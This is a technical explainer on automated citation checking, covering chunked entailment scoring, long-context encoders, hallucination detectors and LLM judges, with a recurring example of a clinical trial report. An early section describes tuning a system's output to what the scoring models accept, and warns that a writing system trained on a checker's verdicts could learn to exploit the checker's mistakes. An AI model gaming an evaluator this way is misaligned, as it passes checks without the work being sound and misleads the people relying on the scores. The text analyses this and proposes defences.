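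At CheckThat! 2026, a competition in automated fact-checking, one team openly tuned its text and measured the gain. In Task 3, systems received a claim, a verdict and a set of web pages and had to write a fact-checking article with citations. The final score was the unweighted average of four measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Scoring model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | The generated article with a human-written article | RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI |
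| Citation precision | Cited sentences with their sources | Llama-3.2-1B, answering yes or no |
| Citation recall | Cited sentences with their sources | Llama-3.2-1B, answering yes or no |
| Coverage | Sources cited with sources provided | None, a simple count |

The entailment measure divides both articles into chunks of three sentences. For each chunk of the generated article, it takes the highest entailment score from any chunk of the human article, then averages these scores. It does the same in the other direction and averages the two results. Only the small Llama model tests whether a cited source supports the claim; the entailment measure doesn't, despite its name.

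In *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) describe the University of Technology Sydney's entry, for which they adapted the wording and choice of cited sentences to what the two scoring models accept. This raised the overall score on 3,372 validation examples from 0.496 to 0.524, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.025 to 0.030). The entry scored 0.484 in the competition and came second of 11.

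The gain is small and probably owes little to better support. The system copied its cited sentences from the sources, so nearly all of them should have counted as supported from the start. Yet on the test set, the Llama judge accepted only 33.5% of them before the changes and 38.9% afterwards. Most of the judge's errors were apparently wrong rejections, and the team learned to avoid some of them. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that the scoring rewards resemblance to the human articles regardless of factual content, and that the template text that scored best isn't the prose fact-checkers need. Articles drafted by larger language models scored lower than the template.

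If a developer trains a writing system with a checker's verdicts as the reward, the system could learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, because training reinforces any claim that passes, whether or not the citation is sound. With max aggregation, a claim that repeats a striking sentence and leaves out its qualification gets full reward, so training doesn't teach the system to check the rest of the document. A vague claim that cites a very long document may also get full reward.

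The main defence is to grade the result with a different checker from the one used for training or selection. The grading checker should also combine evidence differently or read the whole source. If both checkers take the highest chunk score, both would pass the 40% claim because of the interim analysis, even if they use different entailment models. People should also review a random sample of the claims that pass.

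The grader should also count what the system leaves out. The winner of Task 3 had 67.1% of its citations accepted, against 29.9% for the Sydney team in the official results. But the winner cited only 56% of the sources provided, while the Sydney team cited nearly all of them. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winner dropped citations the judge would have rejected, although they did not test this. Dropping a doubtful citation is harmless if the system also drops the claim, but keeping the claim without a citation raises the share of citations that pass and leaves the reader with one more unchecked statement.

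## When a supported claim is rejected because its evidence is split

Checking chunks one at a time can also make a checker reject a true claim. The trial report supports the claim "an interim 40% fall in relapses did not hold up in the final analysis", but no single chunk contains both analyses, so a good entailment model should label each chunk "neutral". Under max aggregation the document gets a low score, and the checker rejects the claim even though the model labeled every chunk correctly. A more accurate model wouldn't help. A model that wrongly labels one of these chunks "entailment" might even produce the right verdict, based on only half of the evidence.

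A claim can depend on evidence from several places in a document when it compares figures from two chapters, adds up numbers from separate tables, or sets a company's target beside its later results. In WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their cited pages, the evidence for a claim averages 3.1 sentences. Kamoi and colleagues examined 50 of the claims and found that 68% required some inference from the source, not just matching reworded text. Three evidence sentences in one paragraph cause no trouble, so the number of supported claims wrongly rejected depends on how often the sentences end up in different chunks.

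### The same model with and without chunks

Godbole and Jia isolated the effect of chunking by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B twice on the same claims, with the same threshold of 0.5. In the first run, they gave the model each document in one pass. In the second, they gave it at most 500 tokens of the document at a time, the limit of the much smaller MiniCheck-FlanT5, and accepted a claim if any chunk supported it. The claims came from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people had judged whether a source supports a claim. The table covers only documents long enough to need chunking. It shows six of the 12 datasets, and the last row averages all 12.

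| Dataset | Supported claims accepted: whole document | Supported claims accepted: chunks | Unsupported claims rejected: whole document | Unsupported claims rejected: chunks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences) | 84.4% | 63.3% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| RAGTruth-Yelp (text written from data) | 80.9% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 92.3% | 83.0% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
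| TofuEval-MeetingBank (meeting summaries) | 90.6% | 82.0% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| ExpertQA (answers to expert questions) | 65.2% | 58.4% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| ClaimVerify (answers from search chatbots) | 90.3% | 89.9% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Average of 12 datasets | 86.5% | 79.3% | 64.3% | 69.0% |

When documents were split into chunks, the model accepted fewer claims on every dataset, by 6 percentage points on average. The share of supported claims it accepted fell by about 7 points, and the share of unsupported claims it rejected rose by about 5. On most datasets this looks much like the effect of a stricter threshold, because balanced accuracy hardly changed. On WiCE, however, wrong rejections more than doubled, from 15.6% to 36.7% of supported claims, while wrong acceptances fell only from 13.5% to 9.4%.

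On the full WiCE set, including the shorter documents, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly rejected 15.7% of supported claims when it read whole documents and 35.7% when it read chunks. The smaller MiniCheck-FlanT5, which always reads chunks, wrongly rejected 48.7%. Chunking therefore accounts for 20 of the 33 percentage points between the small model and the large one reading whole documents. A developer who switched to the large model but kept the 500-token chunks would reduce wrong rejections by only 13 points.

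Wrong rejections add up when a single rejected sentence marks a whole text as faulty. In TofuEval, human annotators found at least one unsupported sentence in 35.2% of one system's meeting summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B also flagged 35.2% when given the whole source, but 52.4% when given the source in chunks. Chunking therefore made the system's rate of faulty summaries look about one and a half times as high as it was.

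To test whether separated evidence explained the changes, Godbole and Jia looked at where the words of each claim appear in the source. They computed

R2-diff = share of the claim's word pairs found in the document − highest share found in any one chunk,

where a word pair is two adjacent words. The claim about the interim fall has 14 words and so 13 pairs. Suppose the interim chunk contains four of them, the final chunk contains three others, and the rest appear nowhere. The document then has 7/13 of the pairs and the best chunk 4/13, which gives an R2-diff of 3/13, or 0.23. If one chunk contained all seven, R2-diff would be zero.

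When R2-diff was above zero, verdicts changed from "supported" to "unsupported" more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets, while changes in the other direction stayed below 5% on all 11. When R2-diff was zero, the rate of change was under 10% on 9 of the 11, and Godbole and Jia attribute those changes to noise in the model's verdicts. This pattern fits split evidence well, although R2-diff is a crude measure because it misses evidence that the claim rewords and counts common word pairs such as "of the".

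### Whether chunking inflates scores

In this experiment, the model with chunks caught a larger share of unsupported claims on 11 of the 12 datasets and the same share on the twelfth, even though every extra chunk under max aggregation is another chance for a mistaken "entailment". A likely reason is that a model given the whole document can combine words from unrelated passages and mistake them for support, and cutting the document removes some of those combinations.

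That result may not carry over to the trial report, because most of the documents were only moderately long. An average WiCE source makes four chunks of 500 tokens, while the trial report makes 24, which gives the model six times as many chances to wrongly pass a claim. The benefit of keeping unrelated passages apart could outweigh that risk with four chunks but not with 24. Godbole and Jia also tested chunking on only one model, and a weaker model would probably make more errors per chunk.

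These datasets also weren't designed to include sources that support a claim in one place and withdraw the support in another, so a checker could do well on all 12 and still accept the 40% claim. The experiment is strong evidence that chunking makes checkers reject supported claims, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't make them accept unsupported ones.

### How an entailment model scores half the evidence

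When an entailment model is given only half of the evidence for a claim, its score is much less than half of what it would be with all the evidence. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, used HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The paragraph about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the paragraph about Temple gives the position. Kumar combined each question and its correct answer into a statement and scored it with a DeBERTa entailment model of 184 million parameters.

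| Premise | Mean entailment score |
| --- | --- |
| One needed paragraph | 0.103 |
| Both needed paragraphs | 0.560 |
| One needed paragraph and one distractor | 0.127 |
| Two distractors | 0.025 |

A distractor is a paragraph that looks relevant but isn't needed. The last two rows come from a comparison on 200 questions, in which the two needed paragraphs together scored 0.540.

The length of the premise doesn't explain the gap. The pairs of needed paragraphs were the shortest, averaging 148 words, while a needed paragraph with a distractor averaged 172. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help the single paragraphs much either. At 0.10, the lowest value tested, only 16.1% of the needed paragraphs that contained the answer passed.

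Kumar then ran the same procedure on SQuAD, where one paragraph contains the whole answer. Needed paragraphs scored 0.693 on average, and distractors from the same article scored 0.015. The AUC was 0.951, compared with 0.669 for single paragraphs on HotpotQA, so the model could evidently tell needed paragraphs from distractors when one paragraph was enough.

Kumar tested whether a system should discard retrieved paragraphs with low entailment scores before it writes an answer. On HotpotQA, discarding them lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 13.4 points compared with keeping all five retrieved paragraphs. A citation checker doesn't choose what a writer reads, but under max aggregation it also relies on scoring each passage against the complete claim, so it should give similarly low scores when the evidence is split. HotpotQA can't show how often this will happen in citation checking,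 because its designers chose questions that need more than one paragraph. All the entailment scores also come from one family of models.

### Overlap and mixed chunk sizes

Overlapping windows are the easiest remedy, and they help when a chunk boundary splits a short passage. *SEEK* (2026), a paper on multilingual fact-checking, also points out this weakness in fixed and sentence-based chunks. An overlap of 100 tokens keeps passages of up to about that length whole in at least one window.

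Much of the split evidence is further apart than that. Zhang and colleagues found that when a summary sentence drew on several source sentences, those sentences did not all fit in a five-sentence window at least half the time. For chemistry papers, 71% of such cases spanned 15 sentences or more. Five sentences of 20 words take about 130 tokens. A window holding both analyses in the trial report would need more than 10,600 tokens.

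The mixed chunk sizes in HallDetect, the checker from Oukelmoun and colleagues, should help more, since the larger chunks can hold evidence that is further apart. But each size keeps the boundaries of the one before, so two neighboring sentences on either side of the document's midpoint share no chunk except the whole document. The same is true of the trial report's two analyses. For a long source, that chunk far exceeds a small model's input limit. Shifting the boundaries from one size to the next would put the neighboring sentences together in a smaller chunk, but not the two analyses.

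### Joining passages before scoring

A checker can instead combine passages from different places into one premise and score the claim against it, as SENTLI and InfUsE do with individual sentences. The passages have to be short enough to fit in the model's input together with the claim. With a 512-token limit and a 30-token claim, two passages can have about 239 tokens each, so two of the 400-token windows won't fit.

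Choosing which windows to combine is harder. Forty windows make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Kumar reduced the number by pairing the paragraph that an embedding model ranked closest to the question with each of the others. For five retrieved paragraphs this takes 4 model calls instead of 10, and for 40 passages it would take 39 instead of 780. The top-ranked paragraph was one of the needed ones for 92% of HotpotQA questions. It was one of them for 77.8% of questions in MuSiQue, a harder set with 20 candidate paragraphs per question instead of 10, and a long report has more candidates than either.

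A search based on the claim alone can easily miss the second passage. The question about Corliss Archer, for example, doesn't mention Shirley Temple, whom the second paragraph is about. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) handles claims that need several pieces of evidence by searching in steps. Each new query combines the claim with the evidence already found, and the model judges all the evidence together at the end. In the Corliss Archer example, once the first search returned the paragraph about the film, the second could use Temple's name.

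Joining passages can also lead to wrong passes. When Kumar took the highest-scoring of the ten pairs, it was the correct pair only 44.4% of the time, although it included at least one needed paragraph 92.2% of the time. For a true claim, a wrong pair can still produce the right verdict, but a reviewer would see the wrong evidence. For an unsupported claim, a misleading pair could be enough for a pass. (The statements in this test left out the answer, so a citation checker, which has the complete claim, might choose better.)

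Taking the highest score of many pairs gives an unsupported claim more chances to pass, as it does with chunks. It is safer to choose the passages first and score the joined premise once.

### Splitting the claim

The checker can also split the claim instead of joining the passages, and accept the claim if every sub-claim passes. "An interim analysis found a 40% fall in relapses" passes on the early chunk of the trial report, and "the final analysis did not confirm the interim result" passes on the late one.

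*MiniCheck* found no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting claims into parts, perhaps because splitting also causes wrong rejections. If a checker accepts 90% of supported sub-claims and its errors are independent, it accepts all three parts of only 73% of supported three-part claims. When a claim's evidence is all in one chunk, splitting adds this risk for little benefit. A developer could check the whole claim first and split it only if it is rejected, although this also gives unsupported claims a second chance to pass.

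Some claims can't be split properly without looking at the source. "The woman who portrayed Corliss Archer held a government post" contains two facts but omits the name that connects them. Kumar tested the equivalent problem with questions from MuSiQue, which come with ready-made sub-questions. The task was to find the paragraph needed for a later step.

| Statement built from | AUC (guessing = 0.5) |
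| --- | --- |
| The original question | 0.546 |
| A sub-question written by a language model that saw only the question | 0.533 |
| A sub-question written by a language model that also saw the top retrieved paragraph | 0.637 |
| The dataset's own sub-question | 0.840 |

Good sub-questions helped a great deal, but the language model's own sub-questions produced less than a third of that gain, and only when the model had some of the source text. The gain disappeared when the retrieved paragraph was the wrong one. It also disappeared for questions with three or four steps, perhaps because Kumar's prompt asked for only one follow-up question. For a citation checker, this suggests giving the splitting step the most relevant passage along with the claim.

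Automatic splitting also misses sub-claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods with handmade splits of two sentences, one about Alfred Hitchcock and one about the mathematician John Nash. The methods missed many of the sub-claims in the handmade splits. One of the sentences paired the verbs "captivate" and "inspire" with both audiences and filmmakers, and no method produced all four combinations. If the source supports only three of them, the checker may pass the claim without testing the fourth.

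All but one of the methods also left Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees together in one sub-claim. If a source mentions the degrees in different chunks, the checker can wrongly reject that sub-claim, just as it can the original claim. It can also wrongly accept the sub-claim when the source supports only one of the degrees. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that the model tended to accept unsplit claims on evidence for only part of them. Two sentences are too few to show how often splitting goes wrong, but both kinds of error are easy to look for in a sample of a checker's own sub-claims.

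Even a complete split can lose the connection between a claim's parts. *VERISCORE* (2024), which presents a method for checking the claims in long answers, warns that verifying the shorter claims does not verify the longer one. For example, both parts of the claim "the interim fall did not hold up because patients left the trial" could pass on a report that mentions the departures but does not attribute the result to them. Sub-claims can also pass on unrelated chunks.

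A checker can avoid many of these wrong passes by using the sub-claims only to find evidence and the whole claim to decide:

1. Score each sub-claim against every chunk, and keep the sentence or short passage that supports it best, with its section heading.
2. Join these passages in the order in which they appear in the document.
3. Score the original claim against the joined premise, and accept it only if it passes.

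For the claim about the interim fall, the premise would contain both analyses. For the claim about patients leaving the trial, it would contain both facts but no link between them, so the model should output "neutral". The last step adds one model call per claim. The model still has to connect the passages, and even when given both needed paragraphs, Kumar's model averaged only 0.560. The procedure would need testing on labeled claims before anyone relied on it.

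To save money, a developer might apply the joint check only to claims that fail the first check. The research-agent evaluation *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* works similarly. It accepts a claim if an entailment model is more than 99% confident that a chunk supports it, and passes every other claim to a language model. A claim with split evidence should score low on every chunk and so reach the language model, which will help if the model receives the separate passages together. This doesn't help with the 40% claim if the interim passage scores above 0.99, because the check then stops before any model has read that passage together with the final analysis.

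## Using an entailment model built for whole documents

A model that takes the whole document as its premise removes the need to split the document and combine scores. In Godbole and Jia's test on WiCE, using whole sources instead of chunks more than halved wrong rejections, though those sources were only moderately long. The choice of model matters more for longer documents, because a model may not be able to use all the text its input limit allows.

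### How the input limit grew

Older entailment models stop at 512 tokens largely because of attention, the step in which a model compares tokens to work out how each affects the meaning of the others. If the model compares every token with every other, n tokens need n² comparisons. That is about 262,000 for 512 tokens and 144 million for the trial report, roughly 550 times as many.

Longformer, released in 2020, avoids most of this work through sparse attention. Most tokens attend only to neighbors within a fixed window, while a few selected tokens attend to the whole text. With a window of 512 tokens, a text as long as the trial report would need about 6 million comparisons. But two distant passages can affect each other only indirectly, through the selected tokens or over several layers.

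Longformer did worse than a truncating RoBERTa on DocNLI, and it also failed a later test on longer documents. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) paired book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens with summaries averaging 505. GPT-4o put an error into about half of the summaries by adding an invented sentence or rewriting one to contradict the original. After training on such pairs, Longformer had a precision of 47.9%, no better than guessing. The average chapter alone exceeds Longformer's usual limit of 4,096 tokens, so truncation may have contributed to the poor result.

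The team's own model combines the chunks before it gives a verdict. RoBERTa-large turns each 256-token chunk into a list of numbers. An attention layer then compares the lists for up to 32 chunks of the chapter and 8 of the summary, and the model gives one verdict. Unlike max aggregation, this design could learn that a late chunk undermines an early one. However, the published results are inconsistent. The team reports a balanced accuracy of 67.2% for its model and 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini, but its model's precision and recall imply only about 58%. The same calculation, with faithful summaries as the positive class, reproduces the reported figure for GPT-4o-mini. The 32-chunk limit also restricts the model to 8,192 tokens of the source, which would leave out the trial report's final analysis.

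Later models changed how they record each token's position. BERT and RoBERTa learn a separate vector for every position up to 512 and have none for position 513. Rotary position encodings instead rotate parts of a token's representation by an angle that grows with its position. For tokens at positions m and n and a rotation speed θ, the two angles differ by

(m − n)θ,

so attention depends on the distance between the tokens. The formula has no maximum, but a model can become unreliable at distances it never met in training.

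ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, uses rotary encodings and alternates layers of local attention with layers of full attention. Kovács and Recski (*LettuceDetect*, 2025) credit this attention scheme with letting it handle 8,192 tokens efficiently. To reach that length, developers train the model on shorter texts first and then on long ones. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) used documents of more than 2,048 tokens for the long-text stage, and scores on XNLI, a set of short entailment pairs, stayed stable. Training on long texts therefore doesn't seem to harm ordinary entailment, but this result doesn't show that a model can judge long premises.

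A longer input limit helps more on some tests than on others. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) compared 512-token and 8,192-token versions of the same encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for a classifier to use. The longer version scored 5.56 points higher on tasks chosen to need long documents, but only 0.86 points higher on existing datasets that contain some long documents. In *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025), a ModernBERT search model scored 43.1 when given complete corporate sustainability reports, including some longer than its 8,192-token limit, and 25.4 when given the reports in overlapping windows. Neither result comes from an entailment test, but both suggest that encoders can benefit from more text when the task requires it.

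Extending ModernBERT from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens takes one more adjustment. A method called YaRN divides the slower rotation speeds by a factor s:

θ′ = θ / s.

With s = 4, tokens 32,000 positions apart differ by the same angle as tokens 8,000 apart did before, so the angles stay within the range the model was trained on. The table shows each limit applied to the trial report and a 30-token claim.

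| Model | Input limit (tokens) | Share of the report | Includes the final analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 512 | 4% | No |
| Longformer | 4,096 | 34% | No |
| ModernBERT | 8,192 | 68% | No |
| ModernBERT with YaRN | 32,768 | 100% | Yes |

### SpanNLI: evidence and verdict together

ContractNLI, which Koreeda and Manning released in 2021, was an early test with long premises and short claims. Its contracts average about 80 sentences, and a tenth have more than 4,400 tokens. Annotators also marked the passages that support or contradict each claim. Koreeda and Manning trained a model called SpanNLI to jointly select the relevant passages and decide whether the contract entails or contradicts the claim.

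Schuster and colleagues compared the whole-document model with SENTLI, which scores one sentence at a time. Both models had been trained on contracts. In the table, evidence precision is the share of passages selected by the model that annotators had also marked, measured at the setting where the model finds 80% of the marked passages.

| Model | Evidence precision | F1, entailment | F1, contradiction | Average F1 |
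| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpanNLI-large | .793 | .834 | .357 | .595 |
| SENTLI | .580 | .754 | .521 | .637 |

SpanNLI was much better at finding evidence and somewhat better at recognizing entailment, but SENTLI scored higher on average because it recognized far more contradictions.

SpanNLI-large averaged .713 and SENTLI .895 even when Schuster and colleagues gave the models only the marked passages and left out neutral claims, so poor searching doesn't explain SpanNLI's weakness. SENTLI's extra training on about 1.65 million ordinary entailment pairs doesn't explain the gap either, because a T5-large model without that training scored .893. The main reason may be that the underlying language models differ. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against joint training. SpanNLI also has the advantage of showing the reader which passages it relied on, which many later long-input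 models don't do.

### LettuceDetect

Kovács and Recski built LettuceDetect to check answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. Its ModernBERT model takes the source, the question and the answer, in that order, and labels each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated, meaning that the source does not support it. A developer can use it to check citations by replacing the answer with the claim and rejecting the claim if the model flags any token. This suits partly supported claims because the model can flag the one word that lacks evidence.

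The larger of two versions has 396 million parameters. On RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, it identified faulty answers with an F1 of 79.2%, compared with 63.4% for a prompted GPT-4-turbo. Its F1 on news summaries alone was only 59.7%. The model processes 30 to 60 examples a second on one graphics processor.

These results don't show how well the model would work on a long source. RAGTruth inputs average 801 tokens and the longest has 2,632, so neither training nor testing used more than a third of ModernBERT's window. Kovács and Recski also set the limit for training at 4,096 tokens. Raising the setting to 8,192 would let the model accept two thirds of the trial report, but it hasn't been trained to judge an answer against that much text.

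### A 32K model against an 8K model

In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended the smaller ModernBERT to 32,768 tokens and trained a detector of the same kind. They note that clinical trial reports are often 20,000 to 50,000 tokens long, so some exceed even this limit.

Encoders learn by restoring hidden words, which they can usually guess from nearby text. Training on long documents can therefore teach a model to ignore distant text. To counter this, Liu, He and colleagues chose some words that appeared in both halves of a document and hid them in the second half, so that the model had to use the first half to restore them. They also penalized changes to the parameters that mattered most to the original model.

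The researchers then trained the detector on 21,290 answers, most of them from RAGTruth. For the long-document test, they took stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, had a language model write responses about them, and inserted hallucinations into half of the responses. The test set has 337 samples averaging about 17,500 tokens. The precision figures below aren't in the paper but are calculated from recall and F1.

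| | 32K model | 8K model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples truncated | 0% | 95% |
| Hallucination recall | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Hallucination F1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Implied precision | 0.46 | About 0.5 |

Recall is the share of hallucinations that the model flagged, so the 8K model missed 94% of them. Liu, He and colleagues attribute this to evidence outside its window, but losing evidence should make a detector flag more text, because true statements also start to look unsupported. Recall would hold steady or rise, and precision would fall. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the first paper, describes this effect in answers about computer code, where truncating the context makes many correct names look unsupported.

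A more likely explanation is that truncation removed the answers. The answer comes last in the input. If software joins the three parts and cuts everything after 8,192 tokens, a source of 17,500 tokens fills the whole window, so the model receives none of the answer and has nothing to flag.

The numbers fit this explanation closely. According to the detector's model card, *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector*, truncation affected 320 of the 337 samples. The other 17 make up 5.0% of the test set, and the 8K model's recall was 5.6%. If hallucinations were spread evenly, finding all of them in those 17 samples and none elsewhere would give a recall of 5.0%. Detection is unlikely to have been perfect, so probably either some truncated samples kept part of their answers or the 17 contained more than their share of hallucinations. The implied precision also supports the explanation. About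 half of what the 8K model flagged was hallucinated, which is similar to the 32K model's precision. A detector that had lost only its evidence would probably have flagged much more supported text.

The card's sample code also joins the source, question and answer into one string and truncates it at 24,000 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, the same code would remove the answer from nearly every sample. If the researchers passed the source and the answer as a pair, the tokenizer would have shortened only the source. Neither the paper nor the card specifies which method the researchers used, so the explanation is unconfirmed. The benchmark and the models are public, so anyone could check it by counting the answer tokens left in each truncated input.

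The baseline also weakens the comparison. The paper's table calls it an "8K Model", but the card identifies it as LettuceDetect, which other researchers trained on somewhat different data. A fair test would run the same detector on the full source and on a shortened one, keeping the answer intact both times, for example with Hugging Face's `only_first` setting. Liu, He and colleagues argue that chunking often fails, but the study has no baseline that scores the document in chunks, so its result can't show whether one 32K window is better than 40 small ones.

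### What the 32K model can do

The 32K model's own scores don't depend on the faulty comparison. With the full source in its input, it missed 45% of the hallucinations, and more than half of what it flagged was apparently supported. A language model wrote the responses and the annotation was automatic, so some of those false alarms may be unplanned mistakes that were never marked.

The detector could well do worse on real citations, because errors that a language model inserts on request tend to be easier to detect than those it makes unprompted. An inserted sentence may clash with the rest of the response, so a detector could flag it without using the source. Running the detector on the same responses paired with unrelated sources would show how often this happens.

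On short documents, the 32K model's token-level F1 was 0.53, against 0.62 for the large LettuceDetect. That is a clear loss for a checker that has to find the exact unsupported words, though Liu, He and colleagues call the results comparable. Model size probably explains much of the gap. The model card lists 53.8% for the 32K model and 56.3% for LettuceDetect's base version, which is about the same size. The 32K model was slightly better than that version at deciding whether an answer contains any error, at 76.6% against 76.0%.

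The distance between two passages is a more serious limit. Liu, He and colleagues hid a word and measured how well the encoder could restore it from an earlier mention. After standard training on long documents, accuracy dropped sharply once the mention was more than 1,000 tokens away. Their training method kept the encoder reliable up to roughly 2,000 tokens, but it still struggled at 4,000 and beyond. They attribute the limit more to the training than to the position encodings, so a better training method might extend the range.

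In a 17,500-token input with the answer at the end, only about the last 11% of the text is within 2,000 tokens of the answer. The detector still found over half of the hallucinations, and it may have done so by flagging statements for which it found no nearby support. That would catch many invented sentences but also flag true ones with distant evidence, which would fit the low precision. The 2,000-token range may not carry over exactly, because restoring a hidden word is a different task from judging an answer.

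For the trial report, the verdict could depend on the range. With the claim at the end of the input, the final analysis is about 1,000 tokens away and the interim analysis about 11,600. The detector might correctly reject the 40% claim because it makes good use of the final analysis and little use of the interim one. If a report gave the final result near the beginning and the interim figure in an appendix, the same detector might accept the claim.

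The claim "an interim 40% fall in relapses did not hold up in the final analysis" is harder to check because it depends on both passages. A 32K window fits both passages in one premise, but the detector may still flag "40%" as unsupported. A developer can test for this by moving the decisive passage around a long document and checking whether the verdict changes.

The 32K model is fast enough to score long documents whole. On one AMD graphics processor, it took about 11 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens, 32 for 16,000 and 63 for 24,000. Scoring the trial report with the same model as 24 chunks of 512 tokens, at 2.1 milliseconds per chunk, would take about 50 milliseconds, although larger batches might reduce that. Stopping after 16 of the model's 22 layers cut the time for 24,000 tokens to 47 milliseconds and kept 97% of the F1 on validation data.

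### A newer pair of detectors

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues trained two successors to LettuceDetect on the same data. One is mmBERT, an encoder with 307 million parameters and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The other is Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, which they trained to list the unsupported parts of an answer. The table shows how closely the parts each model flagged matched the parts that were actually unsupported.

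| Type of source | F1, mmBERT (8,192 tokens) | F1, Qwen (32,768 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excerpts from research papers | 0.579 | 0.749 |
| Wikipedia sections | 0.708 | 0.817 |
| RAGTruth | 0.528 | 0.574 |
| All sources, including code | 0.642 | 0.689 |

Qwen has about six times as many parameters, which is a more plausible explanation for its lead than its longer window, which is probably not the main reason. Every RAGTruth input fits within the smaller limit of 8,192 tokens, yet Qwen did better there too. The other samples should also seldom exceed that limit, because the research-paper samples contain only the five excerpts that a search step ranked highest and the Wikipedia samples come from single sections.

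Kovács, He and colleagues don't report results by source length. Liu, He and colleagues write that the gap between their two models grows with length but give no figures. A developer therefore can't tell from either paper how accurate these detectors are at 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens.

### Locating the evidence

Token-level detectors mark words in the claim but don't show which passages in the source support or contradict them. If a detector accepts a claim about the trial report, an editor who wants to confirm the verdict must still search 9,000 words. Schuster and colleagues recommend an ordinary classifier when the claim is short and the whole premise fits in the model's input, because the model can then interpret each sentence in context. They recommend splitting the premise when the user also needs to know which passage determined the verdict.

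A checker can do both by following the whole-document verdict with a search for evidence. It could then show the editor the sentences with the highest entailment and contradiction scores. SENTLI's top-ranked passage was one that annotators had marked in 61% of cases, without any training on contracts, compared with less than 1% for random ranking. The sentences shown to the editor may not be the ones that affected the whole-document verdict most, because the two models work separately.

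Comparing the two verdicts can also show which claims need review. If a single sentence entails the claim but the whole-document model rejects it, other text may undermine that sentence, or the model may have failed to use distant evidence. If the whole-document model accepts a claim that no single sentence entails, the evidence may be split across sentences, or the model may have joined unrelated passages. The 40% claim should fall into the first group. If the sentence-level model gives the final analysis a high enough contradiction score, the editor would see it beside the interim result.

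## Using a language model that reads the whole source

A general language model prompted to check a claim (a long-context judge) can read the whole source without special training. Unlike most long-input classifiers, it can also quote the passages that support its verdict. But its verdicts depend heavily on its instructions, and it may still use the source poorly.

### What goes into the prompt

The prompt should contain the full text of the source, the claim, and enough of the text around the claim to show what its pronouns and names refer to. Surrounding text helped in the related task of finding the paper that an excerpt from a computer science article should cite. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) let their agent request the text around the excerpt. Adding this option alone to an earlier agent raised accuracy from 36.2% to 53.1%, although removing it from their complete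 system lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

The verdict prompt that Metropolitansky and Larson wrote for VeriTrail is a useful model because it sets the order of work. The judge has to:

1. restate the claim and list everything that must be true for the claim to be true,
2. quote the relevant sentences with their numbers, or stop if there are none,
3. look for quotes that conflict and decide whether the text clearly favors one side,
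4. do the same for quotes that readers could reasonably interpret in different ways, and
5. decide whether the remaining evidence strongly implies the entire claim.

For the 40% claim, the second step should identify the interim and final analyses, and the third should resolve the conflict in favor of the final one. If the text favors neither side, the judge sets the conflicting evidence aside and judges the claim on the rest. The claim could then pass if the report's abstract repeats the 40% figure and the judge omits that sentence from the conflicting evidence. A citation checker should instead not pass a claim while a conflict remains unresolved.

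Quotations save an editor from searching the report, and a program can check that they are real. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used gpt-5-mini as the judge to trace citation errors in three deep-research systems. The judge must copy the supporting passages word for word. A program looks for each passage in the source, and the judge then decides in a separate call whether the passages together support the sentence. If either check fails, the judge receives the reason and tries again, up to five times. The researchers leave out cases that still fail. A citation checker should send such cases to a person, because they are probably harder than average.

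Checking quotations for an exact match in the source catches invented ones, but it doesn't show whether the judge left out a passage that undermines the claim. In their extraction prompt, Hirsch and colleagues request only supporting passages, so a judge could quote only the interim analysis and still pass every check on the 40% claim. The judge should also have to quote anything that contradicts or limits the claim.

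### How the wording of the grades moves verdicts

Many judges use a scale with a middle grade for partial support. Hirsch and colleagues adapted their scale from LongCite, an earlier project on citations in answers about long documents. Its top grade, "fully supported", requires the source to support only "most information" in the statement. "Partially supported" means that the source supports more than half of the statement, but a small portion is missing or contradicted. A statement with 80% of its content supported fits both definitions. In the prompt's example of partial support, the source supports one of two key points, which is not more than half.

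Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, uses four grades and links each to an action. An author can leave a supported citation alone, should add missing qualifications to a partially supported one, should remove or replace an unsupported one, and should review an uncertain one. (SemanticCite judges retrieved chunks of 512 characters instead of the whole source, but its scale would work for either.)

To see how much the wording matters, take the claim "the trial followed 600 patients for two years, compared the drug with placebo and found it well tolerated". Suppose the report never mentions whether the drug was well tolerated but supports the rest of the claim.

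| Scale | Requirement for the top grade | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hirsch and colleagues, support test | The source supports most of the information | Fully or partially supported |
| Hirsch and colleagues, passage extraction | The source supports all factual claims | Not supported |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | The source strongly implies the entire claim | Not fully supported |
| Haan | The claim and source align completely | Partially supported or unsupported |
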